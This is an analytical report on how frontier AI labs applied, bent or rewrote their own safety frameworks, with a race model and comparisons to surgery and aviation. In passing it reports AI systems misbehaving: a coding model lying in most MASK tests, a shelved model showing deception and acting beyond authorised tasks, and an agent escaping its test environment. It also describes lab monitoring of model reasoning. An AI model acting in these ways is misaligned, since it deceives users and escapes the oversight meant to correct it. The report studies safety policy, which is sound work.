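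Google's case depends on what counts as a new model. On 12 February 2026 it released an updated version of Deep Think, a mode in which Gemini 3 spends longer on hard problems. The update scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. In its framework, Google promises new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance."

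A Google spokesperson told Gallagher's group that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. When the group asked again, Google added that it had also done further safety evaluations and that their results supported the launch. Gemini 3.1 Pro came out the following week with its own report, and Gallagher suspects that Deep Think had been running on this newer model. Google described Gemini 3.1 Pro in its announcement as the upgraded core intelligence behind the previous week's Deep Think results, which supports the suspicion.

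The comparison with Gemini 3 Pro exaggerates the effect of the update, because the earlier version of Deep Think had already scored about 45%. Still, nearly doubling a score is a material increase in any ordinary sense of the phrase. Google may well have done the tests its framework called for, but for a week it failed to show any results to people outside the company, and its first answer suggested that none were needed.

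xAI had the simplest rule of the three companies. Its framework of August 2025 said it would not deploy a model that lied at least half the time on MASK, a test that first establishes what a model treats as true and then counts how often it contradicts this under pressure. About a week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, a coding model with a dishonesty rate of 71.9%. The company replied that the limit didn't apply because the model was meant for coding.

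This argument has some merit, since many of the test's questions have little to do with writing software. But xAI had chosen the test and the limit only days before, and could have included an exception. Gallagher adds that a dishonest coding agent may be more dangerous than a dishonest chatbot, because it acts on a computer with less supervision. xAI's later model Grok 4.1 Thinking scored 49%, one point under the limit. The company may have made it more honest for good reasons, but a limit that permits lying in nearly half of cases offers little protection.

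### Launches where the rule held

On 22 May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and activated its stricter safeguards against biological weapons for the first time. In one of its trials, people who used the model to plan how to acquire such a weapon scored about two and a half times as high as people who had only the internet. Anthropic could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the threshold for these safeguards, so it applied them without confirming that it had. It added filters that block dangerous biological questions and tightened the protection of the model's weights.

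Eight days before the launch, Anthropic made its security standard easier to meet by narrowing it to exclude theft by staff with access to the systems that handle the weights. The change was defensible because stopping such insiders is extremely hard, but the timing suggests that Anthropic adjusted part of the rule to what it could manage by launch day. The filters were the more important protection against ordinary users, and Anthropic had them ready.

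In early August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its next model, Astra, had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. A model at this level can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI's framework requires it to halt further development of such a model until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI paused parts of its work on Astra, and Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that this might be the first time a leading lab had publicly slowed a model because of its hacking abilities.

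OpenAI also paused about two weeks of training and put its largest planned run of reinforcement learning on hold. eWEEK's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) describes the new monitoring, in which software checks a model's reasoning and actions for signs of trouble. If staff can't confirm within 30 minutes that an alert is false, the process stops. Monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed for the work it covers.

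On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model had reached the Critical level and would need stronger safeguards. Two days later, OpenAI began releasing it as GPT-6 Astra, first to a limited group of organisations. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that paying ChatGPT users would get the model within days, and that OpenAI would reserve the model's most powerful hacking abilities for a small group of trusted testers.

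Whether the rule held depends on how strictly one reads it. OpenAI spent time and computing power on safeguards it would otherwise have skipped or postponed, which is good evidence that the framework affected the launch. But it paused only parts of the project rather than halting it. In 2025 OpenAI had said it expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level, yet it announced the rewrite only after Astra's test results, so it was deciding what that level required while it had a finished product waiting.

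The clearest refusal came a few weeks later. On 28 September Reuters, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The *Journal* reported more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

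### What separates the two groups

Clear wording and measurable limits don't explain the difference by themselves. xAI had a plain numerical limit and launched anyway, whereas Anthropic applied its biological weapons threshold cautiously even though it required a good deal of judgement. A clear limit does make a breach obvious. Anyone can see that 71.9% is more than the 50% in xAI's framework, while people can still argue about whether OpenAI broke its rule on GPT-5.3-Codex. But this helps only if somebody then imposes consequences for the breach.

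Someone with the power to refuse a launch would presumably help, but the public record can't show how much. Executives had the final say in all of these launches. Jain explained the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra, but nobody has reported whether OpenAI's safety staff could have blocked the model if Sam Altman had wanted to release it.

Differences in outside attention fit the pattern better. Critics noticed the three disputed releases only afterwards, and the companies had little reason to expect trouble. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra two months after the Hugging Face attack, when prosecutors, reporters and its own staff were watching. Anthropic faced less scrutiny in 2025, but it had built much of its reputation on the policy it was applying.

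The commercial cost of obeying a rule is probably at least as important. Anthropic could obey its rule and still launch, because its filters were ready. OpenAI already had GPT-6 Astra on sale when it shelved the next version, and had a replacement about a month after the planned release. A model that deceives people and exceeds its instructions is also a worse product, so OpenAI might have shelved that version for commercial reasons alone. No company in these cases gave up an important product for long because of its own safety rule. The sample is also skewed, since a lab that delays a model for safety reasons may never tell anyone.

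The companies also responded differently to unclear evidence. Anthropic couldn't rule out that Claude Opus 4 was dangerous, so it added the safeguards. In February, OpenAI had no reliable test of autonomy for GPT-5.3-Codex and treated the safeguards as unnecessary. In August, it did much as Anthropic had when it released Astra. The Hugging Face attack came between those two decisions and very likely changed how OpenAI treated doubt. NASA's managers had also faced inconclusive data, and they took it as permission to launch.

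A company can write the cautious answer into its procedures so that it doesn't depend on the mood after an accident. OpenAI has begun to do this, and says that Astra and similar models now have to pass an alignment evaluation before staff can use them internally. OpenAI also argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on the same day as the GPT-6.1 Astra report, that labs should have to document the safety of a frontier training run before continuing it. The people who want to proceed would then have to make the case that it is safe, which is what Morton Thiokol's engineers had expected on the night before the *Challenger* launch.

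Barkett and colleagues also recommend this, and add that whoever can halt a launch should not report to managers under pressure to ship. OpenAI's 2025 framework gives the chief executive both roles, and the company has not said whether the new version will separate them. Without that separation, a safety case could become another form that staff fill in to meet the launch date, like the surgical checklists that hospitals recorded as complete but teams barely used. NASA's formal review before every flight did not stop the launch of *Challenger*, which Thiokol's managers had recommended in a signed document.

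## Why did the promise to pause development not become a norm?

In September 2023 Anthropic promised to stop making its models more powerful whenever its safety measures fell behind. It withdrew the promise in February 2026 without having announced a pause under it. By then OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also made some of their safety commitments depend on what competitors did.

### The promise and its exceptions

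Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels, loosely modelled on the levels that laboratories use for handling dangerous germs. The models of 2023 needed level 2. Level 3 was for models that would substantially increase the risk of a catastrophe through misuse, or that showed early signs of being able to copy themselves and survive without human help. Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling" of its models, delay their release, or both, if it could not meet the requirements for a level.

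Staff were to test a model each time its effective compute (computing power adjusted for better training methods) had grown fourfold, and at least every three months. Anthropic designed the tests to give a warning before a model became dangerous. If a model set off a warning and the required security wasn't ready, staff would stop training and check for a false alarm. If the model had already passed the next threshold, they would lock down its weights, and senior leaders would decide whether to delete them. Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

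Anthropic's board could revise the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps oversee the company. Anthropic expected most revisions to be small. It could imagine loosening the rules substantially only in "a situation of extreme emergency", such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. Even then, it would consult governments first. Anthropic wrote in a footnote that other companies' dangerous models would not make it acceptable for its own to be dangerous.

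Many outsiders took the pause commitment as a binding promise, and Anthropic encouraged them to. *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic's statement responding to the British government's interest in such policies, said the company was adopting its policy unilaterally and called the pause commitment perhaps the policy's "most notable aspect". Some critics later said that Anthropic employees had repeatedly told them to hold the company to it.

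Version 2.0 of the policy, in October 2024, kept the promise to pause but greatly widened the exception. Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent ones, because Anthropic would then be adding little to the total risk. It would have to admit how dangerous AI systems, including its own, had become and press the US government to act. This exception also appeared in a footnote. In May 2025, Anthropic still introduced the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" dangerous models without adequate safeguards.

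Anthropic loosened smaller rules too. After its first year under the policy, it reported that it had finished one round of tests three days late, and it extended the interval between tests from three months to six. In March 2025 it dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level before training models that needed the level below. Anthropic gave a sensible reason each time, and it tightened the policy elsewhere, for example by adding a threshold for models that could automate AI research. But a standard can weaken even when there is a reason for each change, as it did when NASA's engineers accepted more and more damage to the shuttle's seals.

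### What changed in version 3.0

Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, was a complete rewrite.

| | Version 2 (2024–25) | Version 3.0 (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| If safeguards aren't ready | Use equally safe temporary measures, or withdraw the model and pause training | No general promise to pause |
| If competitors are less careful | Anthropic may lower its safeguards, under conditions | Anthropic promises less from the start and does more if competitors do |
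| Security against theft by governments | Required for the most capable models | Recommended for the whole industry |
| Existing filters and security | Required | Required |
| Assessment of risk | Reports on a model's abilities and safeguards | A report on the overall risk every three to six months, covering some internal models too |
| Plans for better safeguards | Requirements for future safety levels, partly undefined | A published roadmap of nonbinding goals |
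| Outside review | Yearly check that Anthropic followed its procedures | The same, plus expert review of some risk reports |

Anthropic now separates what it will do itself from what it thinks every developer should do. It says it "cannot commit to following" its recommendations for the industry "unilaterally". It kept the Responsible Scaling Officer, the anonymous channel for reporting breaches, and the rule that the board must approve changes. If it goes ahead with a risky model partly because competitors' models are just as risky, the board and the trust must approve the risk report.

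Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations, both involving models that could roughly double the pace of AI progress. The first is when it has a clear lead over every competitor, and this promise lasts only as long as the lead. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, but Anthropic has not yet done the same. In Granovetter's terms, Anthropic had presented itself as a lab with a threshold of zero, meaning it would pause even if nobody else did, but its threshold is now all of its competitors unless it is clearly ahead.

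Later updates partly softened this. In April Anthropic clarified that it was free to pause in other situations, and in the July version it says it "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer. Anthropic also gave the trust the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. But it now has to show the full risk reports to only 200 employees, rather than to all staff with regular clearance.

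The roadmap has produced some results. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that in October the company finished an automated system for finding ways around its biological-weapons filters, almost three months early. The system was meant to do at least as well as all the participants in the company's public bounty programme combined. Anthropic set this goal and judged the result itself, but the goal was specific enough that missing it would have been embarrassing.

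### Anthropic's own assessment

When Anthropic published version 3.0 of its policy, it said the earlier version had pushed it to build better filters against weapons questions, which had proved affordable to run. It also said that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted similar frameworks within months, and that lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union had drawn on the idea. The claim about filters is the most convincing, since Anthropic had them ready when Claude Opus 4 needed them. The policy deserves a little less credit than Anthropic gave it for the other companies' frameworks, because researchers at all three had been working on the idea together.

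Anthropic also named three failures. First, the danger thresholds turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer show that the risk was low, but this wasn't enough to show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were unclear. Such trials take so long that a more powerful model is available before they end.

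Second, Anthropic had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would persuade governments to act. But governments moved slowly, and the American government had become more interested in competitiveness and growth.

Third, no company could provide the strongest safeguards alone. Anthropic cited the research organisation RAND, which had judged that protecting model weights from the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

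The third failure doesn't by itself justify dropping the promise, because Anthropic's 2023 policy was written for exactly this situation. It committed the company to stop if a model needed safeguards that the company couldn't provide. Anthropic therefore also had to argue that stopping would do harm. It said that if careful developers paused and others did not, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research and influence events.

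### Karnofsky's argument

Holden Karnofsky, who had helped METR develop the idea of responsible scaling in 2023, led the rewrite and had pushed for it for about a year. He argued that the old rule was distorting Anthropic's judgement of its own models. If staff concluded that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, the company would have to pause, possibly for years, because it couldn't realistically meet the security requirements in time. Karnofsky felt enormous pressure to find that models lacked the dangerous abilities or that the safeguards were nearly good enough. He didn't think the pressure had led Anthropic to make any unreasonable decisions, but he expected it to grow.

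This is plausible. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet do the work of a junior researcher at the company, a threshold that would have triggered further requirements. It admitted that this ability was becoming hard to rule out and that its assessment was more subjective than it would like. METR later criticised Anthropic's evidence on a closely related question. But that evidence appeared in a report from around the time of the rewrite, so it can't show whether the old rule was to blame.

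Karnofsky also doubted that one company pausing alone would warn others of the danger. Because the evidence was ambiguous, he expected other people to think the company had overreacted, while its competitors would find it easier to recruit and raise money. He thought commitments work best when they are ambitious but achievable. The weapons filters fit that description, but security against the best state hackers did not.

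If a penalty tempts a company to misjudge its models, though, the company could keep the penalty and have an outside body judge them. Anthropic might have asked such a body to decide whether a model had crossed a threshold. Karnofsky thought no suitable body was ready, which was a fair concern in February 2026, but eight months later a team from METR was working inside the company.

### The critics and the replies

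Critics mainly object that Anthropic broke a promise people had relied on. Some had taken jobs there, or defended the company to others, because they believed it would stop if its models became too dangerous. They accepted that details would change, but they saw the condition for pausing as central to the policy. In the critics' view, a company that can drop a commitment as soon as it becomes expensive was never really committed. They also point out that the people who made this decision stand to become very rich if Anthropic keeps growing.

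Karnofsky accepted that Anthropic was responsible for giving the impression of a binding promise. But he argued that the company had always said it could revise the policy, that the text had covered the case of careless competitors, and that the revision had taken a year of hard work. He also said he had seen few specific examples of people relying on the promise.

The critics have the stronger argument. The original policy expressly ruled out using competitors' behaviour as an excuse, and the exception for competitors was not added until October 2024. Someone who joined Anthropic in early 2024 because of the promise had read it correctly. The board could always change the policy, but Anthropic had told readers to expect mostly small changes.

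The effect on safety is less clear. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund wrote that their first reaction was rather negative. They thought dropping the promise made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. In their view, a pause would have attracted attention and might have moved governments to act, whereas a risk report in which Anthropic admits to high risk and then justifies the release would not. They also noted that Anthropic sets its own goals and grades its own progress, and that it must get outside review of a risk report only in narrow circumstances.

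Williams and Freund became more positive after studying the details. They had already doubted that Anthropic would really pause, and thought it better for the company to admit this than to keep a promise it wouldn't honour. Anthropic had not weakened any existing safeguard, and no other lab published such systematic reports on its internal models. But if Anthropic was never going to pause, for more than two years the promise had misled the people who trusted it. They also argued that a company which blames a collective problem should press much harder for regulation, and that Anthropic seemed to be doing less than its own reasoning implied it should.

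Some also worried that other labs would treat the change as permission to weaken their own policies. Karnofsky replied that no lab was going to pause for long on its own anyway, and that abandoning the promise at the last moment would have set a worse example. He hoped competitors would copy the risk reports and the roadmap instead.

### Conditions at the other labs

Anthropic's competitors had already made some of their commitments conditional. In February 2025, Google DeepMind described some of the measures in its framework as recommendations for the whole industry, and said that whether it adopted them might depend on whether other developers did. OpenAI added its exception for cases where competitors are less careful in April 2025. Anthropic adopted almost the same position as Google DeepMind in 2026.

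A less obvious condition in Meta's 2025 framework was whether a model would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out a catastrophic attack. If a competitor's model already made the attack possible, Meta's model might not meet that condition, even if it was just as dangerous.

These clauses predate Anthropic's 2026 decision, so it can't have caused them. The decision removed the clearest example of a lab that claimed it would pause alone. Each clause is reasonable for the company that wrote it, but together they leave no lab to pause first, even if every lab would prefer a general pause.

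### Gan's model of the race

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, tried to measure how strong this problem is. Gan imagines three equal labs going through a dangerous period that begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses how much of its computing power to spend on making its models more capable. A lab that finishes earlier is more likely to win a large commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any lab ruins all three. Going slower usually reduces the danger because safety research has more time to catch up.

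Let V be the amount by which one more month of delay at all three labs reduces the hazard that builds up over the period. Suppose a rule sets the same pace for all three. One of them will win the prize whatever the pace, so as a group they lose only by getting the money later, a loss Gan puts at 0.25% a month. The group should therefore keep slowing down until V falls to 0.25%.

A lab that chooses for itself faces different numbers. If it waits a month alone, the hazard falls by only a third of V, because the other two carry on. All three labs benefit from that reduction, but the one that waited bears the whole cost. It loses the same 0.25% from getting its money later, plus another 2.5% because its competitors are now more likely to win the prize. Waiting is worthwhile only if V/3 is more than 2.75%, so V has to be above 8.25%. The general condition for a racing lab to stop speeding up is

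V = Nr + κ(N − 1)π

where N is the number of labs, r is the monthly cost of getting money later, κ is how much a month's lead improves a lab's odds, and π is the prize's share of everything the labs have at stake. With N = 3, r = 0.25%, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, the two parts are 0.75% and 7.5%. Most of the pressure to race therefore comes from competition for the prize.

| | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of the dangerous period | Chance of catastrophe |
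|---|---|---|---|
| All three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| One lab slows down alone | 0.06% at that lab, 35% at the others | About 20 months for the others | 57% |
| A common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

If one lab holds back alone, it achieves only about 27% of what the same restraint would achieve if it bound every lab. That lab's chance of winning the prize also falls, by Gan's formulas, from one in three to about 1%.

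The model supports only part of Anthropic's case. It shows why a lab would not want to pause alone, but in this example a lone pause still cuts the chance of catastrophe by 18 percentage points, whereas Anthropic had argued that a lone pause could make the world less safe. Anthropic's argument assumes that the labs that continue are less careful than the one that pauses. The model can't be used to test this because it treats all three labs as equally careful.

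The numbers also depend heavily on Gan's assumptions. The 18 months and the 75% chance of catastrophe are inputs to the model, taken from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed that racing labs spend half their computing power on research, and chose the value of κ that would make them do so. The 69 months is an output of the model, calculated from these assumptions.

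If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead, a common rule reduces it to 3.8%, so there is much less to gain. If the chance is below about 12%, no value of κ makes the labs race as fast as Gan assumes. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers with median estimates of 5% to 10%, although those answers weren't specifically about a rapid race. If safety researchers learned nothing from the extra time, delay would only prolong the danger, so even a common rule wouldn't slow any lab down. The direction of the result is more believable than any of the figures.

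### Support for a collective slowdown

Some lab leaders now say they would slow down if everyone did. At Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he would support a pause if every other company and country joined. Under that condition, one small developer anywhere could prevent the pause. He didn't specify what the labs would stop doing or how anyone would check that they had stopped. In Gan's model, every lab would gain by secretly speeding up again, so a pause would not last long without inspections.

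The Irish Times' *Anthropic calls for plan to pause AI development* (2026) reported in June that Anthropic wanted developers to establish a way to slow down or pause if AI systems began improving themselves faster than society could manage. Anthropic again warned that a unilateral slowdown could backfire. The difficulty is knowing when AI systems are improving themselves that fast. Anthropic has tried to define a similar threshold for its own models, revised it in April and again in July, and conceded that it "has proven difficult to operationalize".

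On 30 November Anthropic slowed down alone, at least briefly. Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model* (2026), quoting TechCrunch, reported that the company had put off the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security. Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026) instead described a pause in the general release of new advanced models. A company that delays only a release can keep training the model and using it internally.

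*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company's shares rose on news of the delay. But the delay was six weeks, far shorter than the pause Karnofsky had feared, so the rise is weak evidence of how much a long pause would harm the company.

Dario Amodei announced the delay in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), where he also called for laws to slow the whole industry. He argued that the size of AI's risks depends on human choices, including whether developers are willing, or required, to hold back a model when something looks wrong. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes him as saying he could extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January." This lets Anthropic decide later what progress would be satisfactory, whereas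 the 2023 policy was meant to settle that in advance.

A law that slowed every lab would need a measure of speed that inspectors could check, and the results would differ depending on whether they measured computing power, research spending or test scores. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that Anthropic promised in its October roadmap to have a policy framework on the pace of development by January 15, 2027. Anthropic will decide at about the same time whether to end its own delay.

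## Do lessons from surgery, construction and cars apply to AI?

Surgeons, builders and carmakers learned which precautions worked partly because so many people got hurt. Hospitals could compare deaths before and after a change, and insurers could base a contractor's premiums on its injury record. The disasters that AI companies most fear haven't happened, so nobody can check in the same way whether a safety framework prevents them.

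### How long it would take to count disasters

Researchers can estimate in advance how many cases a study needs. Suppose a precaution cuts the chance of a bad outcome from p1 to p2. To have an 80% chance of detecting the cut at the usual 5% level of statistical significance, each of two equal groups needs about

n = 7.85 × [p1(1 − p1) + p2(1 − p2)] / (p1 − p2)²

If a checklist halves deaths from 1.5% to 0.75%, a study needs about 3,100 operations in each group to detect the drop. The pilot study of the surgical checklist had slightly more than that in each group, drawn from eight hospitals within a year.

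Suppose each AI company has a 1% chance of causing a disaster in any year, and a safety practice halves that chance. The formula gives about 4,700 company-years each for the group with the practice and the group without it. With three companies in each group, collecting that much data would take more than 1,500 years. If the yearly chance were 10%, it would still take about 144 years.

A clean record is also weak evidence that a safety practice works. If six companies each ran a 1% annual risk of disaster, they would have an 83% chance of getting through three years without one. If the practice halved each company's risk, that chance would rise only to 91%.

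Safety norms are harder to establish at AI labs because nobody there can show colleagues anything like the striking fall in deaths that Gawande could show hospitals. An executive who finds a precaution expensive can correctly say that nobody has proved it works.

Airlines also have very few disasters, so they count lesser events that could lead to one. University of North Dakota's *What the AI industry could learn from airlines on safety* (2025) describes how analysts search flight data and anonymous staff reports for signs of trouble before an accident. An AI company could count the times an agent escapes its test environment, as OpenAI's did in July 2026. If each company had two such escapes a year and a new practice cut them to one, data from six companies could show the difference in about eight years. But a company can miss an escape, as OpenAI did. A company that improved its monitoring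 would probably find more escapes at first, and could look less safe than one that didn't check for them.

### AI harms that are common enough to count

Some AI harms are already frequent. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of the people who used ChatGPT in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. By the same formula, a trial would need about 31,000 users in each group to detect a halving of that rate, and ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users. OpenAI could find out within days whether a new safeguard reduced such conversations, though it would take much longer to learn whether fewer people came to harm.

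Fraud and security breaches can also be counted, since banks record losses and companies report intrusions. But it is hard to tell which of them involved AI, and which company's AI it was. A hospital can link a patient's death to the team that operated, but a bank rarely knows whether a chatbot wrote the message that fooled its customer.

Researchers have also measured harm from AI in hospitals. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that selected patients for extra care by predicting their medical costs. Less money had been spent on Black patients with the same conditions, so the system underestimated how ill they were. The developers had worried about bias but missed this error, which outsiders with the records were able to show.

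For harms such as fraud and self-harm, the older industries are a fairly good guide. Companies could publish comparable figures and insurers could eventually price the risk, although companies would then be tempted to hide cases, as building contractors were. A good record on these harms would still be weak evidence about catastrophic risk, because a lab that protects its users well may still be bad at containing its experimental models.

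### Few companies and many secrets

A norm is easier to start when there are so few frontier companies. Six of them could agree to the White House accord within weeks, whereas thousands of hospitals had to be persuaded to use the surgical checklist. Having fewer companies may also reduce the pressure to rush. Gan cites a 2026 model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues in which dividing the same resources among more companies shifts more of those resources towards speed.

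A norm shared by so few companies is also easier to break. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose between safe and unsafe development in a simulated race. They responded to their opponent's last move, and those who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. Players in a game risk far less than a company does, but the result is plausible for real labs, some of which will always be behind.

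Secrecy makes norms harder to establish. Anyone can buy a new car and crash-test it, and outsiders can test an AI model once it is on sale. But they can't test a model that a company uses only internally unless the company gives them access. Gan also cites work by Fudenberg and Koh (2026) in which two firms choose how fast to advance under a shared risk of disaster, and restraint is harder to sustain when each firm can hide how capable its technology has become.

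International banking has partly solved a similar problem by publishing lists. *Repurposing the Wheel* (Narayanan, Seymour and colleagues, 2023) reports that three times a year the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body, names countries with weak controls on money laundering, and that 72 of the 98 countries it had listed had made enough reforms to come off the lists. The paper suggests an equivalent for AI. It followed five workshops on what AI could learn from standards in other fields, held in 2022 by two Washington think tanks, the Center for a New American Security and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET).

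Some of the 72 countries might have reformed without being named, so they aren't all proof that naming works. Being listed can also make bank transfers harder, because the task force calls on its members to scrutinise dealings with the highest-risk countries more closely, and sometimes to take countermeasures. An AI company with a low safety grade faces no such penalty.

### Rules for a product that keeps changing

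Speakers at the CSET workshops said a new American workplace safety rule can take 10 to 12 years. The government's voluntary cybersecurity framework took four years to update, which Narayanan and colleagues considered too slow for AI. They thought private bodies could move faster, as the nonprofit behind the LEED standard for green buildings does. Because AI changes quickly, a test may be out of date before most companies adopt it, which makes it harder to establish a norm that prescribes a particular test.

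Frequent releases can also make broader norms easier to establish. A carmaker may wait years to redesign a model, but an AI lab releases something new every few months, and each release is another chance to publish a system card or invite outside testers. Staff who have done these things ten times are likely to treat them as part of the job.

Medical regulators already know that frequent small changes can add up to a large one. The US Food and Drug Administration can clear some devices quickly if they closely resemble one already on the market. Manufacturers can then make a series of small changes until the latest device differs greatly from the one originally tested. This is called predicate creep. Similarly, if each update to an AI model improved its hacking ability by 10%, no single update might look important, but after ten the model would be 2.6 times as capable at hacking. Google relied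 on this kind of resemblance when it said that the tests of Gemini 3 Pro also covered the updated Deep Think.

Kroll and colleagues describe how Boeing made a similar argument about its 737 MAX, telling regulators that a new subsystem had already worked well in a military tanker. The airliner's version differed in important ways that nobody explained to pilots, and two crashes followed. A sensible rule for AI would be to compare each model with the last one that testers examined fully, rather than with the previous update.

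Another finding from the workshops is that when regulators let large banks choose how much of a financial cushion to hold within a set range, the banks typically chose the riskiest level allowed because it was the most profitable. Anyone who sets a limit for AI models should expect developers to go similarly close to it. xAI's Grok 4.1 Thinking scored just under the company's own limit on dishonesty, which is consistent with this.

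### Who gets hurt

Safety norms are harder to establish in AI companies than in aviation or construction, because the people who would have to take the precautions get little of the benefit. Pilots can die in the crashes they cause, and a contractor's own workers can fall from the roofs they build. When someone uses an AI model to commit fraud or build a weapon, most of the victims have no connection with the company that made the model. The company's staff would also suffer in a global catastrophe, but they would be a tiny share of the victims.

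*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) argues that drug companies, which compete to be first as AI companies do, don't race to the bottom on safety because regulation, liability and customers make them bear much of the cost of their failures. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) adds that AI customers struggle to judge safety and may choose on features and performance instead. The argument about drug companies is persuasive, but it doesn't separate the effects of regulation, liability and customers, so it can't show whether these companies would stay careful if they no longer needed approval to sell a drug.

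*The Flight to Safety-Critical AI* (2020), a study from the University of California, Berkeley, examined whether competition was leading the aviation industry to cut corners on AI. Will Hunt interviewed experts and found limited evidence of a race to the bottom and some evidence of a long, slow race to the top. Companies were keeping newer techniques such as deep learning out of systems that flights depend on, partly because of strict safety rules.

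People who work in aviation have reasons to describe the industry as careful. Hunt's study also predates ChatGPT and concerns companies that can't fly an aircraft until a regulator certifies it. Its findings are good evidence that companies can be cautious under strong regulation and competition, but they don't show that AI developers will be cautious without such regulation.

### Disagreement about what counts as safe

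Everyone in an operating room agrees that the patient should survive, but AI researchers disagree about which dangers are real. Kroll and colleagues reject the idea of AI as a disaster in itself and think talk of hypothetical future systems distracts from harms happening now. Many of the people who wrote the labs' safety frameworks were thinking mainly of those future systems.

In *Building a Culture of Safety for AI* (2023), AI risk researcher David Manheim lists disagreement about what could go wrong as one of several obstacles, because a safety culture usually depends on shared beliefs about risk. It also depends on reminders. People who work near danger get them daily, but the worst AI risks are rare, lie in the future or fall on others. Most safety cultures rely on routines such as drills and checklists, which don't suit risks that nobody has met yet. AI developers have also taken their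 habits from universities, where few researchers consider the risks of their work, and from start-ups, where people are proud of moving fast. Manheim recommends deliberately looking for future risks, having people attack the company's own systems, and using audits to make poor safety common knowledge.

Some of this has held up. The labs did come to rely on people who attack the labs' own systems, and the resident assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI can tell the public what is missing. Manheim was probably too pessimistic about routines, since the leading labs now routinely test before release. He also overstates the older industries' record when he says that hospitals stop everything for a safety problem. When surgeons deliberately gave a wrong detail during the checklist, somebody spoke up only about half the time.

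Manheim treats the reforms after the Three Mile Island accident as a prototype. A commenter on his post *Safety culture for AI is important, but isn't going to be easy* objected that the far worse accidents at Chernobyl and Fukushima came later. This objection to the American reforms is weak because they didn't govern Soviet or Japanese plants, but it shows that a safety culture in one country doesn't protect people from reactors in another. Similarly, norms among American AI labs don't protect people from AI developed in other countries.

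Disagreement about risk makes it harder to agree on when to stop, because that requires a common view of how much risk is too much. It is a smaller obstacle to norms about testing and disclosure, because someone who expects a test to find nothing can still agree to run it and publish the result.

### What hospitals lost when they copied aviation

Hospitals have been borrowing from airlines for decades, so their experience shows what can happen when a safety practice moves to a new field.

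The most successful borrowed practice was probably crew resource management, which trains people to work as a team and question one another. *Error Reduction in Healthcare Through Team Training and Cultural Transformation* recounts how airlines developed it in the late 1970s after crashes partly caused by poor communication and deference to the captain. Neily and colleagues (2010) studied similar training at American veterans' hospitals. Deaths among surgical patients fell by 18% in a year at the 74 hospitals that had trained their staff, and by 7% at 34 that hadn't yet. The result is encouraging, even though the researchers didn't assign hospitals to the training at random.

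Incident reporting did much worse. In American aviation, staff send confidential reports of near misses to NASA, which doesn't employ or license them, and a pilot who promptly reports an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty. England's health service set up a national reporting system in 2003. According to *A Safety-II Perspective on Organisational Learning in Healthcare Organisations*, the English system collected more than 4 million reports, over three times as many as American aviation had gathered since 1976, but long-term studies found little evidence that care had become safer. *Duties of Candour in Healthcare* notes that reviews of such systems have consistently been as discouraging.

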